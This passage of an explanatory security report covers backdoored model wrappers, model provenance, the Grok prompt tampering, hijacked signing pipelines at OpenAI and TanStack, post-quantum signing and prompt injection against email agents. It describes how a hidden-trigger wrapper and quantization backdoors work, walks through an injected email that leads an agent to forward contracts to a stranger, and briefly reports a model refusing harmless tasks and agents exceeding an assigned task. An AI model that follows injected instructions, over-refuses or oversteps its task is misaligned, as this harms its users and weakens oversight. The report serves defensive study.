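4. If both match, the wrapper adds the attacker's text to the model's reply. Otherwise, it leaves the reply unchanged.

Someone who reads only the settings file sees two strings that look meaningless, and the wrapper behaves normally when tested with different settings. The name "conjunctive" refers to the need for both conditions to hold at once.

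Arif and colleagues tested the attack on 15 models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The hidden check worked as designed every time, and the added text, a harmless banner, appeared in 90% to 100% of final outputs, depending on the model. Most test scores barely changed. For example, accuracy on one test of recognising positive and negative reviews fell from 91.3% to 90.8%. A developer who looked only at such scores would probably not notice anything wrong. The researchers also uploaded a working example to Hugging Face without triggering a security warning.

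When a signature covered the model but not the wrapper and settings, the attack still succeeded 73% to 82% of the time. The drop in the success rate is odd, because signing the weights has no effect on the wrapper. Arif and colleagues attribute lower rates in their tests to the way programs displayed, read or filtered the outputs. The figures are therefore better evidence that the attack works despite partial signing than of how much partial signing helps.

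The attack works only if its secret key is present when the application runs, and an attacker who only uploads files would need some way to put it there. A simpler malicious wrapper could change replies without a key, though a reviewer might find it more easily.

Signing the whole bundle should stop both versions if the attacker changes files after an honest publisher has signed them, provided the application checks the signature and refuses to start if the check fails. Arif and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from how signatures work.

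The OpenSSF format covers chat templates, but wrappers are harder to cover because developers often copy one from an example, edit it and keep it with their own application. The lab cannot sign a wrapper it has never seen, so the company that assembles the application needs to sign the finished bundle. Arif and colleagues also propose comparing the wrapper's hash with an approved one each time the model runs. This check blocked their attack and added less than 0.5% to the response time.

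### Models built from other models

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights on purpose, so nobody can check the result by converting the original again and looking for an exact match. The company that fine-tuned the model can sign its own version, but users may not learn which model it started from. If someone later finds a backdoor in the original, companies will need that information to know which other models to check.

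NVIDIA built some of its Nemotron models from its own weights, some from Meta's Llama and some from Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. NVIDIA publicly documents these origins, but its signature on a Qwen-based Nemotron model would identify only NVIDIA.

*Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's origins remain visible after a new publisher has trained and renamed it. The researchers, from Cisco and a company called VAIL, used Cisco's fingerprint, which compares models' weights, and VAIL's, which compares their responses to fixed inputs. For each Nemotron model, they calculated what share of the most similar models in a catalogue belonged to the Qwen family.

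| Documented origin of the Nemotron models | Qwen share by weights | Qwen share by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Share of Qwen models in the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the expected order. The models built from NVIDIA's own weights were about as similar to Qwen as the catalogue average when compared by weights, but more similar than average when compared by behaviour. One possible reason is that NVIDIA used Qwen models to generate some of its training data, although Chang and colleagues could not rule out that differences between the methods and catalogues explained the result.

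These group averages are much less reliable for judging a single model. Measured by behaviour, the Qwen share ranged from 0% to 54% for models built from Qwen and from 1% to 38% for models built from NVIDIA's weights, so an investigator who found a share of 25% could not tell which group the model belonged to. Some of the models were also closely related, so the study contained less independent evidence than it would have with the same number of unrelated models.

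The fingerprints are more useful for deciding what to investigate. Cisco suggests that after someone finds a flaw in a model, companies could use them to look for models derived from it that are missing from publishers' records. Cisco's open-source *Model Provenance Kit* runs the weight comparison, but only on models whose weights can be downloaded. Anyone investigating a closed model would have to rely on its behaviour or on the publisher's records.

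A signed link to the original model, as in CoSAI's second level of maturity, would be simpler and more precise if the publisher is honest. Fingerprints could then help catch publishers who left out an ancestor model. Chang and colleagues also recommend that the record include models used as teachers or to generate training data, since their influence may not be visible in the weights.

### The change to Grok's system prompt

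Changing a few sentences in a system prompt can cause serious trouble. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people on X asked about unrelated subjects. According to xAI's statement, reported in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, telling it to give a particular response on a political topic. The person had got around xAI's review process for prompt changes.

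xAI did not identify the person or explain how they avoided the review. It was also not the first such incident. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had blamed an unauthorized change in February as well, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

If xAI's account is right, a signature on Grok's weights would have stayed valid after the prompt changed. The company needed change control, which software teams commonly use for code. Someone proposes a change, another person approves it, and the system records both names and installs only the approved version. Signatures can enforce this if the release system signs a prompt only after the second person approves it, and the servers load only prompts with a valid signature. An employee acting alone could not then change the prompt unless they could also change the release system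 or the servers.

xAI promised extra checks to stop employees from changing prompts without review. It also set up a round-the-clock monitoring team and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Publication should help outsiders find a bad instruction, but only if the published prompt is the one in use.

Two months later, the published prompt apparently did not match the one in use. Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI blamed the prompt rather than the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that some of the text xAI blamed was missing from the history of its published prompts. He recommended that xAI update the public copy automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt,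 because the manual process was clearly inadequate.

The July incident also showed that reviewing a prompt file may not be enough. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the team's explanation that the trouble began with an update to "an upstream code path", meaning code that ran earlier in the process. The team removed the outdated code and reorganised the system. Companies therefore need to review and sign both the fixed text of a prompt and the code that assembles it. Parts that change with each conversation, such as the date or a user's question, cannot have a permanent signature.

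Few outsiders could have checked other companies' prompts at the time. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not publish the prompts for their most advanced systems. A company can control changes to its prompts internally without publishing them, but users then cannot tell whether the instructions have changed. Even when prompts are published, users need one of the checks on remote services to know what a server has loaded.

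### How much better records would help

Supporters of signing can reasonably reply that most of these problems come from signing too little. Liu and Tsai propose that the maker of a quantized copy sign a list of everything used in the conversion: the hash of the original, the recipe, the calibration data, the other components and the build environment. Independent groups would repeat the conversion and publish signed results in a transparency log. Users could then check the log instead of repeating the conversion themselves.

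The extra records would be small, and the main software change is a single compiler setting. A lab could also make and sign the most popular quantized copies itself, so users would not have to trust a stranger for those. But people want many different versions, so independent copies would probably remain common.

Exact records would not make a malicious original safe. An attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and badly after quantization. Sharif cites a 2025 attack that succeeded 88.7% of the time. Anyone who repeated the conversion correctly would get the same harmful copy, and every hash would match. Liu and Tsai could not get one such attack to work in a brief trial on a small model, but that is weak evidence that the attack fails in general. Developers should test the quantized versions that people will use as well as the original.

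A larger rebuilding project would show how much of the quantization problem comes from poor records. The four repositories in the main trial all came from one publisher, which discloses more than most, and the trial did not cover methods that quantize models on GPUs. Researchers could ask many publishers for their settings and try to reproduce all 148 copies whose weights and calibration data seem to be available. If nearly all matched, better records would solve most of the problem. If many did not, companies would need to rely more on trusted hardware. Any mismatch found to be deliberate would also be valuable evidence, since Liu and Tsai's study measured whether people could check these files and did not look for tampering.

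Whole-bundle signing needs testing in real applications. With a company's permission, testers could change one line of a signed chat template, wrapper or system prompt and see whether the application still starts. Repeating this at several dozen companies would show how often a signature protects the system people use. If most applications started normally, getting labs to sign more files would do little until the companies running the applications began to check the signatures.

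## What is a signature worth when the signer is compromised?

Signing every file in an AI application helps only if attackers can't get the publisher's systems to sign malicious files. Large publishers usually sign through an automated release pipeline, which fetches the source code and outside libraries, then builds, tests, signs and publishes the software. Many libraries run code during the build, so an attacker who takes over one library may be able to run code on the machine that holds the signing key.

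Attackers got this far twice in spring 2026, at OpenAI and at TanStack, a popular collection of open-source libraries for building websites. People who favour signing can treat both cases as configuration mistakes that better engineering would fix. Sceptics can reply that attackers will switch from forging signatures to hijacking whatever produces them.

### OpenAI's Mac signing certificate

On 31 March attackers released a malicious version of Axios, a library that many programs use to exchange data over the web. The Hacker News attributes the attack to UNC1069, a North Korean hacking group. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the company's pipeline for signing Mac apps downloaded and ran the malicious version.

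That pipeline had access to the certificate for four products, including ChatGPT Desktop and Codex. It also had the credentials OpenAI uses for notarization, in which Apple scans an app for malware and records its approval. With both, an attacker might have been able to release a fake ChatGPT app that Macs would accept as OpenAI's.

OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not taken the certificate, based on when the malicious code ran and when the pipeline loaded the certificate. The company also found no malware signed in its name. It still treated the certificate as stolen and replaced it, which was sensible because copying a key leaves the original unchanged.

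The company traced the incident to two gaps in the pipeline's configuration. The pipeline referred to an outside component by a floating tag, which the component's owner can move to different code, instead of by the hash of an exact version. It also had no minimum age for new packages, so it would accept one released that day.

### How TanStack's pipeline published malware

TanStack's pipeline published packages using a short-lived token that GitHub issued on each run, instead of a stored key or password. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, accepted the token as proof of identity, and the pipeline used the same token to sign provenance records through Sigstore. Google recommends this keyless approach for models. The attackers got around it by stealing the token while the pipeline was running.

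TanStack's *Postmortem*, written by Tanner Linsley on the day of the attack, describes four stages:

1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code. An automatic test built the proposed version before anyone had approved it, which ran the attacker's code.
2. This code placed altered files in a cache, a store of downloaded libraries that the project's pipelines shared to save time. The attacker then withdrew the proposal, but the files stayed in the cache.
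3. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer approved an unrelated and legitimate change. The release pipeline started and loaded the altered files.
4. The malware took the pipeline's token from the machine's memory and used it to publish directly to npm.

Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on 11 May, the attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. One of those packages is downloaded more than 12 million times a week, according to an estimate cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. The malware stole cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and login keys from anyone who installed it. If a victim maintained other packages, the malware published infected versions of those too. It reached more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

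Two OpenAI employees' computers were among those infected. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the malware stole a limited set of credentials from code repositories the two employees could access. Those repositories held signing certificates for OpenAI's products, so the company replaced its certificates for the second time in two months. After the Axios incident, it had started introducing a minimum age for new packages, but the two computers did not have that setting yet. OpenAI again found no malware signed with its certificates.

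### Why accurate records covered malicious packages

Each malicious package had a valid provenance record that correctly listed TanStack's repository, its release pipeline and the expected branch of its code. The packages came from a run of that pipeline, but a stranger's code was also running there, and the record could not show this. Comparing the signer with the expected account catches an impostor who signs under another name, but it would not have caught this attack, because the packages were signed under the expected account.

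SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that grades how well a build platform protects its provenance records. Levels 2 and 3 differ mainly in isolation:

| | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the build runs | On a hosted platform that signs the record | The same, with each build isolated from the others |
| Can one build plant files in another's cache? | Possibly | No |
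| Can code in the build reach the signing credentials? | Possibly | No |
| Whom users have to trust | Every developer who can influence the pipeline | The build platform |

Several reports said the malicious packages had Level 3 provenance records. Infosecurity Magazine attributes this claim to StepSecurity, a company that monitors release pipelines. SLSA disputes it, saying that npm's records reach only Level 2 and that a Level 3 platform would have blocked the altered cache.

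The disagreement matters because Level 3 is the top of SLSA's scale for builds, so if the attack had beaten it, pipelines would have no higher level to move to. SLSA has an interest in defending its framework, but its case looks strong because the written requirements for Level 3 prohibit both the shared cache and the exposed token. As StepSecurity points out, a provenance record at either level shows which pipeline made a package, but not whether the pipeline was behaving as its owners intended.

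Level 3 also has limits. Developers on GitHub currently reach it by using a shared build procedure that someone else maintains, so users depend on whoever controls that procedure. An isolated build will also include a malicious library if the project lists it as a dependency. Level 3 would probably not have kept Axios out of OpenAI's pipeline, because Axios arrived as an ordinary download.

AI developers face the same risk if they automate model signing. If an attacker's code ran on the system that signs a lab's models, it might be able to sign altered weights under the lab's real account, and every user's signature check would then pass.

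### What each remedy would have caught

| Remedy | Axios at OpenAI | TanStack's release |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated builds | Little help | Would have blocked the altered cache |
| Keys the build cannot reach | Would have kept the certificate away from the malware | Would have protected the token |
| Pinned dependencies | Could have kept the new version out | Would have protected users who stayed on older versions |
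| Minimum package age | Would have refused a package released that day | Would have protected users, but not the pipeline |
| Alerts on failed runs | No help | Could have revealed the attack within minutes |
| Independent rebuilders | Little help if they used the same Axios version | Would have produced packages without the malware |
| Human approval of each release | Little help against a copied key | Would have held the packages for review |

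Companies can keep a signing key in a hardware security module, a device that signs hashes on request but never exports the key. Malware on the build machine then can't copy the key, but it may still be able to get the device to sign a malicious file. The signing service therefore needs its own check, such as signing only releases that a person has approved.

Pinning a component by hash protects a pipeline when the component's version tags are moved. The Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy* describes an attack on a component that many pipelines use to scan for security flaws. The attackers moved 76 of its 77 version tags. They could not move the other one because a GitHub feature had made that release permanent. Pipelines that had pinned the component by hash would have kept running the old code.

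A minimum age gives other people time to find malware. Outside researchers reported the TanStack malware at about 19:50, less than half an hour after the last malicious package appeared. GitHub's automatic update tool, Dependabot, now waits three days by default before proposing a new version, except for security fixes. Malware can still be discovered if everyone waits, because security companies inspect new packages as they appear. One of their researchers was among the first to spot the TanStack attack. Waiting is less effective against malware that stays inactive for weeks.

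The alert on failed runs would have worked partly by luck, because the attackers' code happened to break TanStack's tests. The failed tests made the pipeline skip its own publishing step, yet new packages still appeared on npm. TanStack had no alert for this and acknowledges that a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

Independent rebuilders would not have loaded TanStack's cache, so comparing their builds with the published package would have revealed the malware's 2.3-megabyte script. Independent rebuilding suits small open-source packages much better than large models.

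GitHub introduced an optional approval step for npm in May. The pipeline uploads a package, and npm holds it until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. A maintainer would surely have questioned 84 unexpected releases, but malware hidden in a release the maintainer was expecting might well have got through. A single approver also doesn't protect against a rogue maintainer, so important projects should require two.

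TanStack's attackers needed three separate weaknesses, and fixing any one would have stopped them, which suggests that such attacks are preventable. In June, GitHub also closed much of the route for everyone by stopping less trusted pipelines from changing shared caches and by refusing, by default, to fetch strangers' code in the riskiest situations. But developers had known about the danger for years. OpenAI had good reason to act quickly after the Axios attack, yet malware reached its signing certificates again six weeks later.

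### How quickly to revoke a certificate

OpenAI announced the Axios incident on 10 April but did not plan to revoke the certificate until 8 May. Revocation can make Macs block new downloads and first launches of every app signed with the certificate, including genuine ones, so OpenAI gave users what it called a 30-day window to update first. Meanwhile, it worked with Apple to stop anyone from notarizing new software with the old certificate. Macs would then block a forged app unless the user overrode the warning. OpenAI promised to revoke the certificate sooner if it saw misuse. It handled the May incident the same way, with a deadline of 12 June.

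Waiting was reasonable because theft seemed unlikely and notarization provided a second barrier. But if the attackers did have the key, they had 38 days to use it between the compromise and the planned revocation. Some users will override a warning if a web page tells them to, just as people ran the script that came with the fake OpenAI model. If attackers are already using a stolen key, a publisher should revoke it much sooner, even if this breaks genuine apps.

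TanStack had almost nothing to revoke, because a Sigstore certificate expires within minutes. The malicious packages will keep passing the signature check, because the log records that they were signed while the certificate was valid. npm does not let publishers withdraw a version that other packages depend on, so TanStack had to ask npm's staff to remove the packages, and people could still install the malware in the meantime. Model hubs that adopt keyless signing will need a quick way to withdraw a signed model.

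Infosecurity Magazine reports that the security company Wiz found the malware could install a program that checked every minute whether a stolen GitHub token still worked. If the owner revoked the token, the program might try to delete the user's files. Victims were better off disconnecting the infected computer first, then revoking the token immediately because the attackers could still use their copy elsewhere.

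### An AI-found attack on a signature scheme

An attacker who can break the mathematics of a signature scheme doesn't need access to the pipeline. In July 2026, AI made such an attack look more plausible. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's Mythos Preview model found a flaw in HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. The model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

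HAWK uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Its security depends on how hard it is to work out that two descriptions refer to the same grid. Earlier researchers had shown that a certain kind of symmetry in the grid would help an attacker, but did not know whether anyone could find one until Mythos Preview did.

The attack cut the estimated work of recovering a key for HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, from 2^64 steps to 2^38. At a billion steps per second, that would reduce the time from 585 years to less than five minutes. Real steps take longer, and the demonstration ran for a few hours. The larger keys proposed for real use remain impractical to attack, but they would need to be twice as long to give the intended security. This would remove much of HAWK's appeal, which was its efficiency. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote the day after the announcement,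 in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026), that HAWK was now very unlikely to become a standard.

Nobody had deployed HAWK, and the review process exists to find such flaws. But the way the model found this one is worrying because, as Green observes, the attack combines well-known tools and needs no fundamentally new mathematics. Other schemes may have weaknesses that people missed because too few experts had time to look. The joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI in December confirmed that this was true of some cryptography already in use, where their researchers found weaknesses that had been there all along.

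### How close the RSA records are to real keys

Three factoring records in 2026 also attracted attention, but they are less alarming for code signing. The records were for RSA challenge numbers, which are public tests of how large a key people can break. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number, and numbers of 895 and 896 bits followed. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) reports factoring the 896-bit number with Claude on 19 September. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs, and the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years.

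RSA signing keys normally have at least 2,048 bits. *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks factoring records, estimates that a 2,048-bit key is about 35 billion times harder to factor than the 896-bit number. At Weis's speed, factoring one would take roughly a trillion GPU-years, or a million years on a million GPUs.

The estimate assumes that nobody finds a better method. The September records came from faster engineering, and even a thousandfold speedup would leave a 2,048-bit key far too hard to break. A new algorithm could make such a key breakable much sooner, so the estimate doesn't guarantee security for the next decade.

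### Moving code signing to post-quantum schemes

The replacement schemes have larger signatures:

| Scheme | Mathematical basis | Public key | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | Elliptic curves | 32 bytes | 64 bytes |
| RSA-2048 | Factoring | About 256 bytes | 256 bytes |
| ML-DSA-87 | Structured lattices | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes |
| SLH-DSA-128s | Hash functions | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes |

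For a 100-gigabyte model, the extra few kilobytes make no difference. A developer with a trusted copy of an old model's manifest can also re-sign it in moments, without rehashing the weights. Agents are harder to switch because they may sign many requests. An agent that signs a million requests a day sends 64 megabytes of signatures with Ed25519, but would send about 4.6 gigabytes with ML-DSA-87.

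Software publishers would have to make the change in roughly this order:

1. Update the programs that check signatures so that they accept the new scheme.
2. Move certificate authorities, timestamp authorities and transparency logs as well, because each of them signs things.
3. Sign new releases with both the old and the new scheme, so that old and new checkers can verify them.
4. Sign older releases again if people still use them, before anyone can forge the old signatures.
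5. Stop accepting the old scheme alone.

The protection starts only at the last step, when the checker requires both signatures. Until then, an attacker who can forge an Ed25519 signature can leave out the ML-DSA one. That last step is also the slowest, because some devices have the key for checking software updates built into the chip and cannot easily change it. Operating-system makers have to lead, so it helps that Apple was among the companies that joined the NSA in urging a fast move, as Chowdhary (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings*.

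The choice of scheme is less clear than it was a year ago. Green notes that the HAWK attack does not carry over to Falcon, a related scheme that NIST is standardizing, and Anthropic says the attack does not affect other candidates. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agrees with other specialists that Anthropic's separate lattice results do not break ML-DSA. CIRG adds that Anthropic found no better way to attack any mainstream lattice scheme with ordinary computers. CIRG also recommends using the highest security level an application can support and combining schemes that rest on different mathematics.

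SLH-DSA would be a good choice to pair with another signature scheme for signing models. Green expects AI to make less progress against ciphers, which are deliberately messy, than against public-key schemes, which need a neat mathematical structure. Hash functions are messy in the same way, and SLH-DSA relies only on them. It signs slowly, but a lab that releases a few models a month would hardly notice.

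### What would settle the dispute

Companies could test their pipelines directly. With permission, testers would slip a harmless marked library into the release pipelines of, say, 100 software and AI companies. Half of the pipelines would meet Level 3, keep their keys on a separate signing service and require human approval. The testers would count how many signed releases contained the marker and how long each company took to notice. If none of the 50 better-protected pipelines released it, their true failure rate for this kind of attack would probably be below 6%. If many did, companies would need to rely less on signatures and more on inspecting what they install.

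Records of real attacks would help too. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* sorts incidents by cause and concludes that projects should never use the automatic trigger that let TanStack's attackers in. A survey of 2026 incidents could also record which defences each victim had. The evidence so far comes mostly from pipelines with known gaps, so it gives little indication of how often attackers beat well-defended ones.

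Outsiders cannot judge how serious the mathematical threat to signatures is until the US government or the AI companies name the affected algorithms. Meanwhile, publishers can measure how fast they could respond. OpenAI needed about a month each time it moved its Mac users to a new certificate, even though the new certificate used the same kind of system as the old one. A company could run a drill in which it replaces the signature scheme itself and times how long its customers' software keeps accepting the old scheme.

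## Does a verified identity limit what an agent does?

An attacker who hijacks a release pipeline has to get code running on somebody's machine, but an email may be enough to hijack an AI agent. The agent reads the message, mistakes part of it for an instruction, and acts on it with credentials that its owner properly issued. Supporters of verified identities say that credentials also set limits, so a well-configured agent can't do much harm even when someone misleads it. Sceptics doubt that the limits can be tight enough to prevent the harm while leaving the agent useful.

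### The confused deputy

The problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers, lost a billing file in about 1977. Customers could run Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to the folder that held the billing file, because the compiler kept usage statistics there. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

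The operating system had checked the compiler's permission correctly. The compiler had authority from both Tymshare and the customer but could not specify which it was using. Tymshare added rules until the condition for letting a program open a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". Hardy's remedy was a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. A customer with no capability for the billing file could not have passed one to the compiler.

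An AI agent is easier to confuse than a compiler because its language model receives the user's request and the text of every email or web page it reads in one sequence, whereas the compiler received the file name separately from its own instructions. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that nobody knows a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of that sequence and ignore them in another. Prompt injection exploits this weakness.

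### How a valid token sends private mail to a stranger

Suppose Ana lets an agent summarise her work email and answer routine messages. The agent has its own verified identity and a ten-minute access token with permission to read and send mail. One morning it reads a message from a supplier that ends with a note asking any assistant to forward all emails about the Harlow contract to records@harlow-archive.example. The agent treats the note as part of its job, finds eleven emails and forwards them. The mail service makes these checks:

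| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Is the agent's certificate valid? | Yes |
| Did a trusted server issue the token, and is it still current? | Yes |
| Is the token meant for this mail service? | Yes |
| Did the agent prove that it holds the matching private key? | Yes |
| Did Ana authorize this agent? | Yes |
| Does the token allow the agent to send mail? | Yes |

The log correctly records that Ana's agent sent eleven emails under her authority. None of the checks tested whether Ana wanted those emails sent to that address.

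*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) describes this gap formally and proposes attaching to each request a cryptographic proof that this agent's request satisfies a particular policy in the current circumstances. The proof can keep sensitive details private.

If Ana's company had a policy against sending contracts to outsiders, the agent could not produce a valid proof for the forwarded emails. But if the policy allowed the agent to write to anyone, the proof would be valid and the theft would go ahead. Most of the protection therefore comes from writing a good policy, which the mail service could also enforce without the proof. The prototype leaves out the circumstances of the request and does not ensure that the agent carries out the action the service approved.

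### Why signing the message does not help

Ana's agent could ignore any email without a valid signature. That would help against an outsider who pretends to be the supplier, but an attacker can also sign a message under their own name. A genuine supplier might also paste in a customer's complaint without noticing an instruction inside it. The signature would then correctly show that the supplier sent the email, including the instruction.

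The agent could also have a rule to follow only instructions Ana has signed. It would still have to read the supplier's message to summarise it, and the model might follow the note anyway. Developers can mark outside text as untrusted before the model reads it, which often helps. But Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) note in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that such defences depend on learned behaviour and offer no firm guarantee.

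### How often prompt injection succeeds

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. In each test, a coordinating agent divided the work among several specialised agents. The team ran 949 cases per model in which an attacker had hidden an instruction in material the agents would read. They also measured how many tasks each model completed without an attack.

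| Model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% |

The newest models in the test, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, resisted attacks far better than GPT-4.1, and their makers have since released newer models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's low attack success rate is weaker evidence of resistance, because it failed most ordinary tasks and may also have been unable to carry out the attacker's. Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the test environment with attacks.

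GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable despite its perfect score. No attack succeeded in 949 cases, but the true success rate for these attacks could be as high as 0.4%. The attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can keep changing a message until it works. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition, published in March 2026, in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model.

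Even a low success rate can be a serious problem if the attacker can try many times. At Fable 5's rate of 1.5%, an attacker who sent 100 messages would have about a 78% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. This is why Willison says that 99% is a failing grade in application security.

### Intent, delegation chains and copied agents

Otsuka and colleagues argue that better credentials will not solve this problem, because cryptography cannot prove what an agent intends. If an attacker hijacks an agent inside a trusted execution environment, the processor still correctly reports that the approved software is running. Companies can add rules that stop an agent when it does something forbidden, but an agent can pursue a bad objective without breaking any of them. This is true, but a service does not always need to know an agent's intent. A mail service that blocks outside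 forwarding would protect Ana's contracts whatever the agent intended.

Chains of agents make it harder to know whose wishes a request reflects. Ana's agent might ask a travel agent to plan a trip. The travel agent then asks a booking agent for a hotel, and the booking agent asks a payment agent to pay. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the standards in April 2026 and found no deployed protocol that would let the hotel verify that Ana had authorized the payment.

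Each agent is supposed to pass on less authority than it received. But services use different names for permissions, so software often cannot determine whether "orders.write" at one company is broader than "bookings.manage" at another. Different companies' logs may not match either. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández cite a design by Prakash for tokens that carry a verifiable chain of delegation. Its checks took less than a millisecond, so the main obstacle is probably getting different companies to adopt one format.

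An operator can also run hundreds of copies of an agent under one identity, and together they could swing a vote or inflate a reputation score. Tying the credential to one processor makes this more expensive, but an operator can use more processors. The problem is smaller inside a company, where a workload identity system can tell the company's own running programs apart.

It may also be unclear who is responsible when an agent causes harm. Otsuka and colleagues found that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents. Strict identity rules can even make agents harder to oversee. If a company blocks every agent that lacks official credentials, employees may move their agents to services the company does not monitor.

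### Agents with borrowed credentials

Many companies fall well short of the setup in Ana's example. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Gravitee in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared API keys, and only 21.9% treated agents as having their own identities. On average, organisations monitored or secured 47.1% of their agents. Gravitee sells software for managing APIs and agents, so it has an interest in making the problem look large.

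*AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reports data from the systems of customers of Nudge Security, another vendor. These customers may not be typical of other companies. Among organisations with at least one agent, the median had seven, and about 44% had more than ten. The agents often used the API key or OAuth permission of the employee who created them, although the article doesn't give a percentage.

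An agent that a sales manager creates this way can reach everything the manager can. It may keep that access after the manager changes jobs, and the logs will show its actions under the manager's name. Old permissions are a risk even if nobody uses the agent any more. In 2025, attackers stole OAuth tokens that companies had granted to Drift's AI chat tool and used them to take data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts.

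Attackers now also use AI agents to find exposed credentials. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026), published on 5 November, reports that attackers used ARTEX, an open-source tool for AI-driven security testing, to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets. Such a secret works like a program's password, so anyone who has it can sign in as that program. Jones (2026), in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets*, writes that the researchers traced sign-ins with stolen but still valid credentials back to 28 October. In one case, the attackers took data from storage accounts and the vaults where a company kept its keys and passwords.

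The attacks can be fast. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke them* (2026) describes a case from Microsoft's report in which an agent began taking data from a vault five minutes after it started searching GitHub. Several of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of Microsoft's interface, and the agent corrected them without human help in about 28 seconds. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, sponsored the article, but the timings come from Microsoft.

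The attackers in these cases used real secrets that the victims' systems accepted, without having to trick the victims' agents. This supports the case for workload identity, which leaves no permanent secret for a developer to post on GitHub. Companies that keep using permanent secrets need to replace leaked ones automatically, because a security team is unlikely to investigate and respond within five minutes.

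### Limiting the damage

The main way to limit the harm is least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access its task requires. If Ana wanted only summaries, she could have given her agent permission to read mail but not to send it, and the mail service would then have refused to forward the contract emails.

Willison calls an agent's combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and external communication the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of them would have protected Ana, but an agent that answers her email needs all three. Narrower permissions can also protect less than they appear to. If the company let the agent write only to people who had already written to Ana, the attacker could qualify by sending her an email.

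Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by 11 researchers from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft. The paper's designs deliberately prevent agents from taking on arbitrary tasks. This restriction suits an agent with one narrow job, but it removes much of what people want from a general assistant.

Short-lived tokens help against theft, but they do little if someone tricks Ana's agent, which needs only a few seconds to forward the emails. A company can also keep credentials in a vault that makes requests for the agent, so that they can't be stolen from the agent. But a tricked agent can still send the vault a request to forward the emails.

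A sandbox restricts the files, programs and network connections an agent can use. It can stop a hijacked agent from damaging the rest of a computer, but if it allows email, the agent can still send private data to a stranger (Tallam and Miller, 2025, *Operationalizing CaMeL*). Limits matter even without an attacker. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation went beyond their assigned task.

An approval request on Ana's phone, like the one for the $950 flight, might well have stopped the forwarding, because she would have seen the unfamiliar address. But if the agent sends 40 emails a day and asks about each one, she will soon stop reading the requests. Willison mentions that Troy Hunt, an experienced security researcher, fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged.

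Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, suggest reserving approvals for riskier actions:

| Risk | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Listing calendar events | A basic check of where the data came from |
| Medium | Moving a file to a shared folder | A quick confirmation if untrusted data influenced the action |
| High | Sending email or money | Full checks and multi-factor approval |

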